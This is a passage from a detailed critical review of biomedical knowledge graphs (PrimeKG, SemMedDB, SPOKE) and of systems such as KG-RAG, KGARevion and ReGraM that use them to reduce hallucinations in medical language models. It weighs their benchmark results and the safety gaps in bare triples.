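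To reduce hallucinations, they ran the model five times on each leaflet and kept only triples that appeared in at least three of the five outputs. If the model produces a particular false triple with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that the triple survives is:

```
P(kept) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵
```

An error that occurs in 20% of runs survives voting about 6% of the time, compared with about 94% for an error that occurs in 80% of runs. Voting therefore removes most occasional slips but rarely corrects misreadings that the model makes consistently.

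Sengupta and colleagues checked 3,549 triples from 100 leaflets by hand. They found 3,427 correct (96.6%), 88 partly correct and 34 wrong. One partly correct triple gave iron as an ingredient of the painkiller OxyNorm, when the leaflet listed iron oxide. They also checked ten leaflets for omissions and found that the model had missed 79 of 619 facts, a recall of 87.2%.

These figures are far better than SemRep's, but the task is easier. Leaflets follow a standard layout and state their warnings directly, while abstracts describe experiments in many different ways. A "correct" triple also only means that it matches the leaflet. A recall of 87% means that about one fact in eight is missing, and a missing fact could be the warning that a particular patient needs.

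A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged 96.9% of the same triples correct. Sengupta and colleagues think this suggests that a model could replace much of the manual checking. They may be right, but similar percentages don't show that the model and the human reviewers flagged the same triples.

### What a bare triple leaves out

Ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Rayeed and colleagues use it as their main example of a contraindication. As a triple, it looks like this:

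```
(ciprofloxacin, contraindication, myasthenia gravis)
```

Suppose a woman with myasthenia gravis is taking ciprofloxacin for a kidney infection and asks a chatbot whether the drug is safe for her. The chatbot retrieves this triple and tells her that the drug is contraindicated. She stops taking it and waits for her next appointment, and the infection spreads to her blood. The triple was true and the chatbot repeated it accurately, but a safe answer would have told her to call her doctor the same day about a different antibiotic, and to get emergency help if she had trouble breathing or swallowing.

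The triple also doesn't record how strong the warning is. When Rayeed and colleagues had four annotators read sentences that matched PrimeKG's contraindications, 82% to 83% were warnings or precautions and only 10% to 11% were outright prohibitions. The "Contraindications" section of the FDA label named just 2.6% of the contraindications the researchers took from PrimeKG. To check whether the matching program had missed some, the annotators read 50 of the cases it had failed to match. They reached a majority view on 49, and in 45 of those the condition was absent from the section.

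PrimeKG's "contraindication" edges therefore range from absolute prohibitions to advice to take care. A chatbot could frighten people away from drugs they need if it treats every such edge as a prohibition, or miss a dangerous contraindication if it treats them all as mild. PrimeKG also has an average of 336 interactions per drug, and the edges don't indicate which of these could put someone in hospital.

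A graph can also omit the patient group a warning applies to, or record it in the wrong place. PrimeKG often attaches an edge to a subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where other sources list the whole disease. A program that looks for an exact match to "myasthenia gravis" may therefore find no warning. PrimeKG's edges also omit dose. MEDAKA records dosage, but as a separate fact about the drug rather than as a condition on a warning.

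A PubMed-derived graph can also obscure the strength of evidence, because a report on one patient and a trial of 10,000 can produce the same triple. If two trials disagree, the graph may contain "treats" from the one that found a benefit and nothing from the other. Cortes, Sundar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* that relations that seem to contradict each other may both be accurate in their own settings. For example, a drug may help adults and harm infants.

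Developers can store this information. The survey *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati, 2026) describes a medical graph that gives every relation a level of evidence and a confidence score. Recording these details takes much more work than collecting bare triples, and it helps only if the software passes them on to the model.

### Negated findings

A sentence reporting that a drug failed to treat a disease names the same drug and disease as one reporting that it worked. To tell them apart, SemRep looks for 354 words and phrases that signal negation, such as "fail to" and "no evidence". It searches only within two concepts of each phrase, so it can miss negation when the phrase is further away.

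Programs that extract relations one sentence at a time can also miss corrections in the next sentence. For example, researchers might write in an abstract that they tested a drug as a treatment for migraine, and then, in the next sentence, that it was no better than placebo. If a program recorded from the first sentence that the drug treats migraine, it could not use the second to correct the error, because the second names neither the drug nor the disease.

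Merged graphs have less trouble with negation because people have usually interpreted the findings already. PrimeKG records 1,193 cases where a disease does not have a particular symptom. But it has no equivalent relation for a drug that doesn't work, so a failed treatment looks the same as an untested one.

### Old data

A test by Chandak and colleagues shows how quickly a graph goes out of date. They looked at 11 drugs that were already in PrimeKG and that the FDA approved for new uses in the year after they built it. Only one had a direct edge to the disease it was newly approved to treat. This was a good result for their purpose, which was to check that the graph contained no information from after it was built. For a patient, though, it means that a search for drugs indicated for type 2 diabetes leaves out tirzepatide, now one of the best-known treatments.

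Anyone can build a newer version of PrimeKG, because Chandak and colleagues published their scripts and instructions, but many researchers use the original. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a February 2026 study of Alzheimer's drugs, describes a PrimeKG with the same 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 edges as in 2023. Missing safety warnings are a more serious problem in an outdated graph than missing new uses for drugs, because they could cause direct harm, while a missing use often only means a missed treatment option.

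Cortes and colleagues reviewed how well 16 biomedical graphs are documented and maintained. They asked yes-or-no questions about matters such as access, sources and updates, and gave full credit for partial compliance. Only RTX-KG2 passed every question. Three graphs (RTX-KG2, Monarch KG and Clinical KG) met all five criteria for updates and versions. Nine had clearly identified stable versions, and only seven had a public place to request corrections. SPOKE scored poorly largely because of its paywall.

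The review can help developers choose a graph they can inspect and keep current. But Cortes and colleagues did not examine the graphs' files or code, so a well-documented graph with a high score can still contain false edges. Two graphs that list the same source may also differ, because their makers may have taken different tables from it.

### Retracted and planted papers

When a journal retracts a paper for fraud or a serious mistake, triples already extracted from it stay in the graph. To delete them, the graph's maintainers need to know which paper each triple came from. SemMedDB's triples come from individual PubMed abstracts, so maintainers can find the affected ones by regularly checking them against PubMed's list of retractions. This is harder in PrimeKG, where an edge contains a relation and two nodes but no reference to a paper. A correction has to reach the source database before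 someone rebuilds the graph.

A paper fabricated to mislead is more dangerous than a retracted one, because there may be no retraction to look for. Extraction software detects whether a sentence states a relation, not whether the relation is true, so a clearly stated false claim can enter the graph. Counting the papers that support a triple helps guard against isolated errors, but it works poorly when someone plants several false papers or when later papers repeat a planted claim.

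It is better to require support from independent research groups and to give more weight to large trials and official drug labels. I think a person should check the source of any fact that could change a treatment before that fact reaches patients. *AI-powered Immune Cell Knowledge Graph (ICKG) with granular immune contexts* describes a similar approach, in which language models extract the relations and people can verify them against the original papers. The graph covers about 24,000 abstracts. PubMed had more than 37 million articles by May 2024, according to *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach*, which is too many for people to check this way. Checking only the contraindications and treatment uses of common drugs would be much less work.

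## Experiments that consult a graph before answering

Most researchers who have given a language model access to a biomedical graph report that its answers improved. Some systems add facts from the graph to the prompt, some have the model write a database query, and others use the graph to check facts the model proposes. Researchers have mostly tested systems they built themselves, so their choice of questions and baseline (the system they compare against) can matter as much as the size of the gain.

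### Adding facts to the prompt

KG-RAG looks up the diseases in a question and adds relevant facts about them to the prompt. In *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024) built it on SPOKE, which by then had 42 million nodes and 160 million edges.

GPT-3.5 Turbo first picks out the disease names in the question. A small model called MiniLM converts each name into a vector of 384 numbers, and the software chooses the disease in SPOKE with the closest vector. This method found the right disease 99.7% of the time, and it tolerates spelling differences that would make an exact match fail. If the question names no disease, the software takes the five diseases most similar to the whole question, which could include diseases unrelated to the user.

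The software then fetches the disease's neighbours in SPOKE. It accepts a treatment only if the drug has reached phase 3 trials, and it ignores gene-disease links that came from text mining. These filters partly make up for the lack of information in a bare triple about the strength of its evidence. The software turns each triple into a rough sentence, such as "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL", and can attach the source and a p-value.

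A well-studied disease may have thousands of neighbours, so KG-RAG keeps a sentence c for a question q only if it passes two tests:

```
cos(q, c) > 75th percentile of the scores for that disease
cos(q, c) ≥ 0.5
```

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the question and the sentence. The percentile rule discards about three-quarters of the facts, however relevant they are. If a disease had 100 facts and 40 of them were relevant to the question, the rule would discard at least 15 of those 40. That may not matter when one fact is enough, but it could when a patient asks for every drug to avoid.

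Soman and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 311 true-or-false questions and 306 multiple-choice questions with five options each. All three models improved with the graph. The largest gain was 71%, by Llama 2 on the multiple-choice questions. This gain is relative, so a rise in accuracy from 30% to about 51% would also count as 71%. Domain experts reviewed the questions, which came from databases of biomedical relations such as DisGeNET and the Monarch Initiative. Because of this source, the questions were well suited to a graph, probably more so than patients' questions would be.

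KG-RAG did much worse on exam questions when another team used it as a baseline in *KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024). With a model of 8 billion parameters, it answered 34.3% of MedQA questions correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 56.6% without a graph. This is probably because many exam questions describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis, so they don't name the disease that KG-RAG would need to look up. But on a set of questions about closely related biomedical entities, KG-RAG scored 41.3% and Llama 3 only 31.9%.

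Putting a relevant fact in the prompt may not change a model's answer. *KG-Guard* (2026), which concerns questions about general graphs, describes how models given a graph may still answer from memory or reason wrongly about its relations.

### Having the model write the query

Pusch and Conrad avoid this problem by having the database supply the answer. They tested 21 models on 50 questions about a subset of PrimeKG with 55,736 triples. Each model wrote a Cypher query, a program checked it, and an answer counted as correct if the query returned the expected list. GPT-4 Turbo got 47 right (94%), GPT-4o got 40, and the best open model, Llama 3 70B, got 23. With only 50 questions, GPT-4 Turbo's true accuracy could plausibly be between 84% and 98%.

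The following queries, written here as an illustration, show what the checker can and can't correct when someone asks which drugs are contraindicated in dermatitis:

```
// Reversed edge: finds nothing
MATCH (d:disease {name:"dermatitis"})-[:contraindication]->(dr:drug)
RETURN dr.name;

// Corrected edge
MATCH (d:disease {name:"dermatitis"})<-[:contraindication]-(dr:drug)
RETURN dr.name;

// Wrong relation: the checker accepts it
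MATCH (d:disease {name:"dermatitis"})<-[:indication]-(dr:drug)
RETURN dr.name;
```

The checker can reverse a query's arrow, as in the multiple sclerosis example, but it cannot detect that the third query answers the opposite question. "Indication" is a valid relation between a drug and a disease, so the system would list drugs that treat dermatitis as drugs to avoid.

Without the checker, GPT-4o would have got hardly any questions right, because it usually asked for a drug's whole record instead of its name, an error that is easy to fix. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes, but the checker could repair only 23% of its faulty queries. Someone who reads Cypher could catch more, though few patients could do this. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) describes tests in which a user can amend the query up to twice, though on graphs about mathematical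 software and spotted hyenas.

Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 47 correct answers to 34 with a simplified prompt and to 42 with a prompt that included example queries. Llama 3 70B improved from 23 to 37 with a prompt that combined examples with a story about the user facing consequences for the model's mistakes. Pusch and Conrad developed that prompt on the same 50 questions they used to score it, so Llama 3 would probably do worse on new ones.

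The test also left out two situations that matter for safety. Every question had an answer in the graph, so no model had to deal with missing information. The score also covered only the query, and a language model may still add something false when it turns the result into a sentence. The 94% is a good result for finding known facts in a small graph, but it doesn't measure how often the final answer was free of hallucination.

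*Knowledge graph–based thought* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents KGT, a system that helps a model query a cancer graph by planning the route first. Suppose a user asks which mutations occur in a particular cancer. KGT identifies the starting point (the cancer) and the type of answer wanted (a mutation). It then finds the shortest routes between those two types in the graph's schema, which lists the kinds of nodes and the relations allowed between them. It picks the route closest in meaning to the question and gives it to the model, which writes the query.

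On 405 questions about cancer, Code Llama 13B scored 24.7% with no graph, 46.6% when it wrote graph queries without KGT, and 92.4% with KGT. GPT-4 scored each answer against a reference. The gain over using no graph is very large partly because experts wrote the questions from the contents of the same graph, so a model without access to it had little chance of answering them. The comparison between the two query methods is more informative and suggests that planning a route helps a weak model.

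KGT can't find a drug if the user misspells its name by one letter. The system in *Conversational No-code, Multi-agentic Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction with ChatDRex* (2025) addresses this by searching for similar names before it writes a query. This search risks matching the wrong drug, and drugs with similar names can have very different uses.

One of Feng and colleagues' examples shows how a correct path can still lead to an unsupported answer. Their graph records that carteolol and propranolol both block the same receptor, and that doctors use propranolol to treat haemangiomas (growths made of blood vessels). The system suggested that carteolol might treat them too. Feng and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test, which is reasonable. But a chatbot would be hallucinating if it told a parent that carteolol treats haemangiomas with only this path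 as evidence.

### Proposing facts and testing them

KGARevion reverses the usual order by having the language model write potentially relevant triples first and then trying to remove the false ones. For a multiple-choice question, the model writes triples for each option separately. In one example, the options are four genes with nearly identical names (HSPA4, HSPA8, HSPA1A and HSPA1B), and the question is which one fits a description. A review step checks the triples, the model revises the rejected ones, and it then answers from those that pass.

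The reviewer doesn't look the triples up in PrimeKG. Su and colleagues first used a method called TransE to give every entity and relation in the graph a vector, so that for a true triple (h, r, t):

```
vector(h) + vector(r) ≈ vector(t)
```

They then trained a language model to label triples true or false using these vectors and a written description of the relation. The trained model can accept a true fact that is missing from PrimeKG. But its label is a prediction, so it can also accept a false one, and the graph may have no edge for a doctor to inspect.

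The system also keeps any triple that contains an entity it can't find in the graph, because the graph may be incomplete. This preserves true facts about new drugs, but it also automatically keeps triples about drugs the model has invented. For patients, it would be safer to label such triples as unverified, as Zhou and colleagues' fact-checking system does.

With Llama 3.1 8B and one round of revision, KGARevion beat the plain model by two to eight percentage points on four established tests, including MedQA, where accuracy rose from 56.3% to 61.8%. The gains were five to ten points on MedDDx, a set of 1,769 questions that Su and colleagues created with wrong options that closely resemble the right one. MedDDx is a less independent test because its questions come from STaRK-Prime, a benchmark built on PrimeKG, the same graph KGARevion's reviewer was trained on.

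Su and colleagues also tested the system without its reviewer, which shows how much of the gain depends on the graph. On the easiest part of MedDDx, the plain model scored 43.4%. When it wrote triples and used them unchecked, its score fell to 29.8%. Adding the reviewer raised the score to 39.2%, and adding revision raised it to 48.3%. This is good evidence that a model's own unchecked claims can lower its accuracy and that checking them helps.

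The pattern was different on BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. The plain model scored 68.7%, the version without the reviewer 73.6% and the full system 76.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from having the model write down relevant facts first, which doesn't require a graph.

Some of KGARevion's improvement on multiple-choice tests may also come from considering each option separately. Changing the order of the options shifted the plain Llama 3.1 model's accuracy by 16 points on average, more than twice its average gain from KGARevion. Changing the labels from A–D to E–H shifted the plain model's accuracy by 12.9 points and KGARevion's by 3.9. This greater stability is useful, but it may not help with patients' questions, which don't come with lettered options.

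The average gain was six points for Llama 3 8B, seven for Llama 3.1 8B and only two for GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-4 Turbo gained 4.6 points, from 65.0%, on expert-level questions from AfriMed-QA, a test of African healthcare. Su and colleagues chose AfriMed-QA because it came out after the models they tested, so the models were less likely to have seen its questions in training.

### Restricting the search region

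Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReGraM* that searching a whole graph brings in too many irrelevant relations. Their system selects a small region of PrimeKG for each question and uses only that part of the graph.

It first classifies the question into one of five areas, such as drugs or genes, and splits it into at most three simpler questions. For each of these, the software finds the medical terms and collects triples connected to them. It then picks triples one at a time, choosing the one with the highest score:

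```
score(t) = 0.7 × Sim(q, t) × w − 0.3 × max Sim(t, t′)
```

Sim(q, t) is the similarity between the question and the triple. The weight w runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and is higher for relations that suit the area. The last term is the triple's similarity to the closest triple already chosen, so it penalises repetition.

Suppose two triples both have a weight of 1.2. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to the question but nearly repeats a triple already chosen (redundancy 0.9), so it scores 0.402. The second is less similar to the question (0.6) but adds more new information (redundancy 0.2), so it scores 0.444 and the system picks it first. The region is complete when it has 15 triples.

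If the system finds enough facts in the graph, it answers using only those. If it finds only a few, the model may propose others from the same region of the graph, which a reviewer like KGARevion's then checks. If it finds none, the model answers from memory and states that the graph contained no evidence. This disclosure is simple and would be valuable in any health chatbot.

Lee and colleagues compared ReGraM with KGARevion, using Llama 3.1 8B and PrimeKG for both. ReGraM averaged 54.2% accuracy across seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 46.2% for KGARevion. Extra facts can't explain the difference, since both systems had the same graph. But ReGraM had fuller descriptions of the relations and a dictionary of alternative names, so better entity linking may account for some of it.

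However, KGARevion scored much lower in Lee and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. These are the results for six of the seven tests, with one round of revision for KGARevion in the original:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B alone (Su and colleagues) | KGARevion (Su and colleagues) | KGARevion (rerun by Lee and colleagues) | ReGraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 67.7% | 73.4% | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| MedQA | 56.3% | 61.8% | 51.7% | 54.4% |
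| PubMedQA | 59.6% | 61.9% | 54.8% | 64.9% |
| MedDDx Basic | 43.4% | 48.3% | 38.8% | 47.1% |
| MedDDx Intermediate | 36.8% | 45.7% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| MedDDx Expert | 30.6% | 40.9% | 33.8% | 45.9% |

KGARevion's rerun scores are 7 to 11 points below its original ones on every test in the table, a gap about as large as ReGraM's reported advantage. The gap is similar on the seventh test, AfriMed-QA, with about 61% in the original paper and 49.9% in the rerun. ReGraM beats the original scores only on PubMedQA and MedDDx Expert, and it scores slightly below the plain Llama model on MedQA and MMLU-Med. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But it's hard to conclude from the table that restricting the region is better in general. It probably helps most with questions like those in MedDDx, which ask the model to connect several entities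 in the graph.

When Lee and colleagues removed the step in ReGraM that classifies the question, accuracy fell by 6.5 points on MedDDx Expert but rose by about two points on MedQA, MMLU-Med and PubMedQA. On the version of MedQA with short written answers, the same change cut accuracy from 51.0% to 2.9%. A drop that large more likely means that the system stopped producing usable answers than that its evidence got slightly worse.

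Lee and colleagues also tested for hallucination directly, which is uncommon in this group. Their abstract reports a 42.9% reduction in the hallucination rate, but this figure is the drop in an "inconsistency score" assigned by a language model, from 46.2 to 26.4, not a count of false statements. On MedHallu (a different benchmark from Agarwal and colleagues' MedHalu), accuracy rose from 10.0% to 43.5%, but the hallucination rate barely moved, from 90% to 89% of answers.

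In another test, the correct choice was "none of the above". ReGraM chose it 19.7% of the time, against 22.0% for KGARevion. Lee and colleagues think that restricting the model to a region of the graph pushes it towards the most plausible option in that region. This weakness is worrying because the graph may not contain a good answer to a patient's question.

### Ranking and refining triples

A single concept in UMLS can have thousands of relations, and many are vague. One triple records only that myopia is "clinically associated with" hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar). *KG-Rank* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to select the useful relations. It finds the medical terms in a question, fetches all triples one hop away, and ranks them. A second model, trained on PubMed articles, then reranks the best ones.

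The experiments tested three methods for the first ranking. One sorts triples by similarity to the question, and another also penalises repetition, much as ReGraM does. The third has the language model draft an answer, then looks for triples similar to the question and draft combined. A draft contains more medical vocabulary than a short question, which helps the search. But if the draft is wrong, the search may favour triples that seem to support the mistake.

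Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on four sets of questions that need long answers. They mainly measured overlap with a reference answer, using scores such as ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. GPT-4's ROUGE-L score rose from 23.0 to 27.2 on 96 biology questions, the 18% improvement highlighted in the abstract. On 104 consumer questions from LiveQA, it rose only from 18.9 to 19.4.

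Word overlap is a poor measure of medical accuracy, because an answer that recommends 200 mg instead of 20 mg would score almost the same as the correct one. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare the factual accuracy of answers written with and without the graph. It rated the graph-assisted answer better 847 times and the plain one better 11 times, with 532 ties. This result is less decisive than it looks because GPT-4 was judging its own answers. When the team adapted the system to use DBpedia and tested it on general questions with right or wrong answers, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, from 60.4% to 61.9%.

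Their main example, the diet of a 53-year-old man with acute kidney failure and liver failure, is also less clear than they suggest. Llama 2 recommended 1.6 to 2.2 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day on its own, and 0.8 to 1.0 with KG-Rank. Yang and colleagues consider the lower range more correct. It may suit some patients with kidney failure, but current nutrition guidelines generally advise against restricting protein in liver disease, and the right amount also depends on whether the patient is on dialysis. Both ranges probably came from the model's training, since a UMLS triple is unlikely to contain a daily amount in grams.

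*Iterative Knowledge Graph Refinement and Integration for Medical Question Answering* (Zou and Wang, 2026) describes a system that gathers evidence gradually. It starts with the entity in the graph that best matches the question, keeps the five most relevant neighbours, and then does the same one hop further out. A graph neural network removes triples that seem unhelpful. The system arranges the rest as a numbered outline, and the language model answers. If a classifier classifies the evidence as insufficient, the system adds the next-best entity and tries again.

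They used two medical graphs, Wiki-MKG and PubMed-MKG, and Qwen3 8B as the language model. The baseline was fairly strong, because the plain model also reasoned step by step and received passages of medical text:

| Test | Qwen3 8B with text | Best rival system | Iterative refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.9% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 57.4% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
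| MMLU-Med | 73.7% | 78.0% | 80.5% |

On MMLU-Med, the best competing method was RAG², which retrieves text without a graph, so the advantage over good text retrieval was only 2.5 points. Refinement also seems to matter less than the title suggests, since removing any one of the four components that Zou and Wang tested lowered the score by no more than 1.6 points.

Zou and Wang trained the system's relevance classifier and graph neural network on the benchmarks' training questions (10,178 in MedQA and 182,822 in MedMCQA), so their description of the system as needing no fine-tuning is true only of the language model. The trained components could learn what examiners tend to ask as well as which facts are medically relevant. A developer who wanted similar results with patients would probably need a large set of patients' questions with known answers.

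One of Zou and Wang's case studies shows that an answer marked correct on an exam isn't always medically safe. The question asks which drug, besides penicillin, to give a 15-year-old girl with bacterial meningitis and dangerously low blood pressure. A rival system inferred septic shock and chose norepinephrine, while Zou and Wang's chose atropine, which the answer key marks as correct. International guidelines recommend norepinephrine as the first drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock. The key may follow an older or regional approach, but systems scored against it get credit for an answer that many intensive-care doctors would reject.

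### The 2026 systematic review

Basu and Huynh reviewed 44 studies of methods for reducing hallucinations in healthcare AI, 12 of which used knowledge graphs. They report that graphs reduced hallucinations by 25% to 45% in specialised medical question answering and helped more with factual questions than with reasoning. These are relative reductions, so a system that hallucinated in 20% of its answers would still do so in 11% to 15%. Retrieval in general reduced hallucinations slightly more, by 30% to 50%.

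The range for graphs summarizes what researchers reported and is not an estimate of the average effect. Basu and Huynh didn't combine the results statistically, because the studies measured different things and most gave only a qualitative assessment. They rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality. Seven were reviews, so some evidence may appear twice. One source they cite as showing that graphs reduce hallucinations is a survey of other work.

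The review also uses at least one range for two different measures. Its table lists an 85% to 95% reduction in hallucinations when people check a system's output, but the text gives the same range for those systems' accuracy. Raising a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% would halve its errors, not cut them by 90%. The figure for graphs doesn't have this problem, but the inconsistency is a reason to treat the review's ranges as rough.

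Basu and Huynh warn that AI developers ran many of the studies and that journals are more likely to publish positive results. The experiments in this section have a similar weakness, because Soman, Su, Lee, Yang, Feng, Zou and their co-workers tested systems they had designed. Other teams reran three of these systems. KG-RAG and KGARevion did much worse than their own papers suggest. When Su and colleagues tested KG-Rank, it beat plain Llama 2 13B on the four established tests but scored below it on all three parts of MedDDx. These reruns weren't neutral, since each team was promoting a competing system. A fair comparison would need an independent group to run all the systems on the same questions.

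Most of the experiments also measured correct choices or successful queries, not false statements in the text a patient would read. Lee's and Yang's teams did evaluate free text, but both used language models as judges and acknowledge that physicians still need to assess the answers.

The review's search ended in April 2025, so it missed ReGraM and iterative refinement, but even those newer systems used models with only 8 billion parameters. Their best MedQA score was 73.3%, while GPT-5.2 reached 90.0% without a graph in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's test. A small model that runs on a clinic's own computer may still be worth improving, especially where patient data must stay on site. KGARevion's average gain fell to two points with GPT-4 Turbo, so the benefit may not carry over for developers who can use a leading model.

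## Tests of whether strong models gain from a graph

A graph can make an answer more accurate only if it supplies something the model lacks. The leading models of 2026 contain far more medical knowledge than the small models most graph systems have used, so they might gain nothing. The cleanest test is to ask one strong model the same questions with and without the graph.

### General models against clinical retrieval tools

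A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues raised a similar doubt about retrieval in general. Three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) outscored OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that retrieve medical evidence for doctors. On MedQA, Gemini answered 97.4% correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, the general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0, while the tools scored 62.6 and 61.3. The HealthBench scores probably come from the easier Consensus version.

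Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers worried the general models had seen the benchmark answers in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on what physicians had asked in practice. The general models won again when physicians scored the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. Three physicians from a pool of 12 scored each answer without knowing which system had written it.

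UpToDate objected that the sample was small and could not be reproduced, and the researchers had released only some of the 100 questions. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. It said the researchers had requested access to its system for their own medical AI and, after the company refused, had concealed this conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

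A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), soon reached the opposite result. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points. GPT-5.5 also gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

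OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, whereas those in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an organisation's ChatGPT service. So in each study, the questions came from users of a product on the winning side. People may bring different questions to different tools, which could explain part of the disagreement. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy did shrink to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench.

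Neither study isolates the effect of retrieval, because both compare whole products that differ in their underlying models and instructions as well as their sources. Feng and colleagues also let the general models search the web. A poor score for OpenEvidence or UpToDate therefore can't show that retrieval made a model worse. Neither study tested a knowledge graph separately.

### The same models with and without PrimeKG

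Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tried to fill that gap by testing four OpenAI models on MedQA questions with no added facts, with facts a simple search found in PrimeKG, and with facts an agent found by writing its own queries. Both work for Samyama, which makes the graph database they used.

The simple search looked for nodes similar to the question and added the triples one hop away. In the other version, GPT-4.1 linked the medical terms to nodes and wrote a Cypher query, retrying up to twice if the query failed or returned nothing. The model under test then received the results. GPT-4.1 wrote the queries for every model, so a weak model could not lose points by writing bad ones.

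| Model | No graph | Simple search | Query-writing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

The largest change was a loss of 3.4 points for GPT-4o mini. The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, so this loss would be five questions. In a second full run, no score changed by more than 5.5 points.

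This is good evidence against a large gain on MedQA, but it can't rule out a small one, because each score has a margin of error of four to seven points. A true gain of two points, the size KGARevion achieved with GPT-4 Turbo, could easily go undetected.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's small pilot suggested that a graph helps weak models and hurts strong ones, but the pattern disappeared when they used 200 questions. The pilot had only eight questions, so the weakest model's 25-point gain was two more correct answers, and the strongest model's 12.5-point loss was one fewer. They had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to stop at the pilot and publish the pattern.

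They also report that 82% of the agent's queries were correct, but they counted a query as correct if it returned at least one row. A query for indications would therefore count even if the question concerned contraindications. The agent retrieved some useful facts, such as the first-choice antibiotics for a patient with diphtheria. It is unclear how often it found the fact needed to answer the question, so poor retrieval may explain part of the null result.

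### Invented facts and a mixed test

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru filled a second graph with fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms to test models on facts they could not have learned. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Without the graph, the models scored between 21.3% and 23.3%. With the same query-writing agent, GPT-4.1 nano reached 98.7% and the other three reached 100%.

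The gain hardly depended on the strength of the model. GPT-5.2 had no more information about a fictional disease than GPT-4.1 nano did, and both could extract the answer once it was in the prompt. Across three sets of invented facts, the models gained an average of 76.6 points.

A further test used a single graph containing 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease, chosen because the models reliably knew them, and 80 invented ones.

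All four models answered every textbook question correctly, with or without the graph. On the invented facts, they scored between 22.5% (GPT-4.1 nano) and 32.5% (GPT-4.1) without the graph, and all scored 100% with it.

The invented half shows that the pipeline works when a model lacks the fact. The textbook half shows much less, because the score was already 100% without the graph. Medicine also has many facts that a model recalls inconsistently, such as a rare warning it includes in one conversation and omits in the next. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that they tested only the two extremes, facts the model reliably recalls and facts it has never encountered.

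The questions were also so easy to look up that a short program with no language model answered all of them by querying the graph directly. Patients rarely ask questions that match one edge so neatly, so 100% accuracy is not a realistic estimate for a health chatbot.

The experiment also does not show that a graph is more accurate than text. In another test, 40 invented facts appeared only in written documents, and the models answered two questions about each. They scored 20% without the documents and 100% with the right passage in the prompt, whether or not software first turned the passage into triples. The graph cost less because the software called a language model once per fact instead of once per question. It also recorded which document each fact came from, although a text system can cite its passages too.

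Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that facts in public graphs are redundant for capable models, and that developers should build graphs from private or very recent data. That advice suits a company that sells graph software, but they also reported that their own product failed to improve MedQA scores, so commercial interest seems unlikely to explain the main finding.

### New drugs with revealing names

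Newly approved drugs are a more realistic test of recent knowledge. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 of them, and the models scored 84% without a graph, largely because of clues in the drugs' names. The ending "-penem", for example, marks a family of antibiotics, so a model could match such a drug to a urinary infection without having read about it. The ending "-trelvir" also pointed to COVID-19.

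The models also had little trouble with some of the less obvious drug names. They matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, in about 83% of attempts, and navepegritide to achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, in about half. They nearly always failed on pivekimab sunirine, which treats a rare blood cancer, but the graph supplied the correct answer.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru therefore concluded more narrowly that a graph helps when a model has not learned a fact and cannot infer it. However, the questions made inference easy, because choosing the most likely of several names is much simpler than saying what a single drug does. A new drug's name may hint at warnings shared by its whole family, but it doesn't reveal the dose or a warning specific to that drug. Patients would need a graph most for doses and drug-specific warnings, which the test left out.

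### Whether facts in public graphs are redundant

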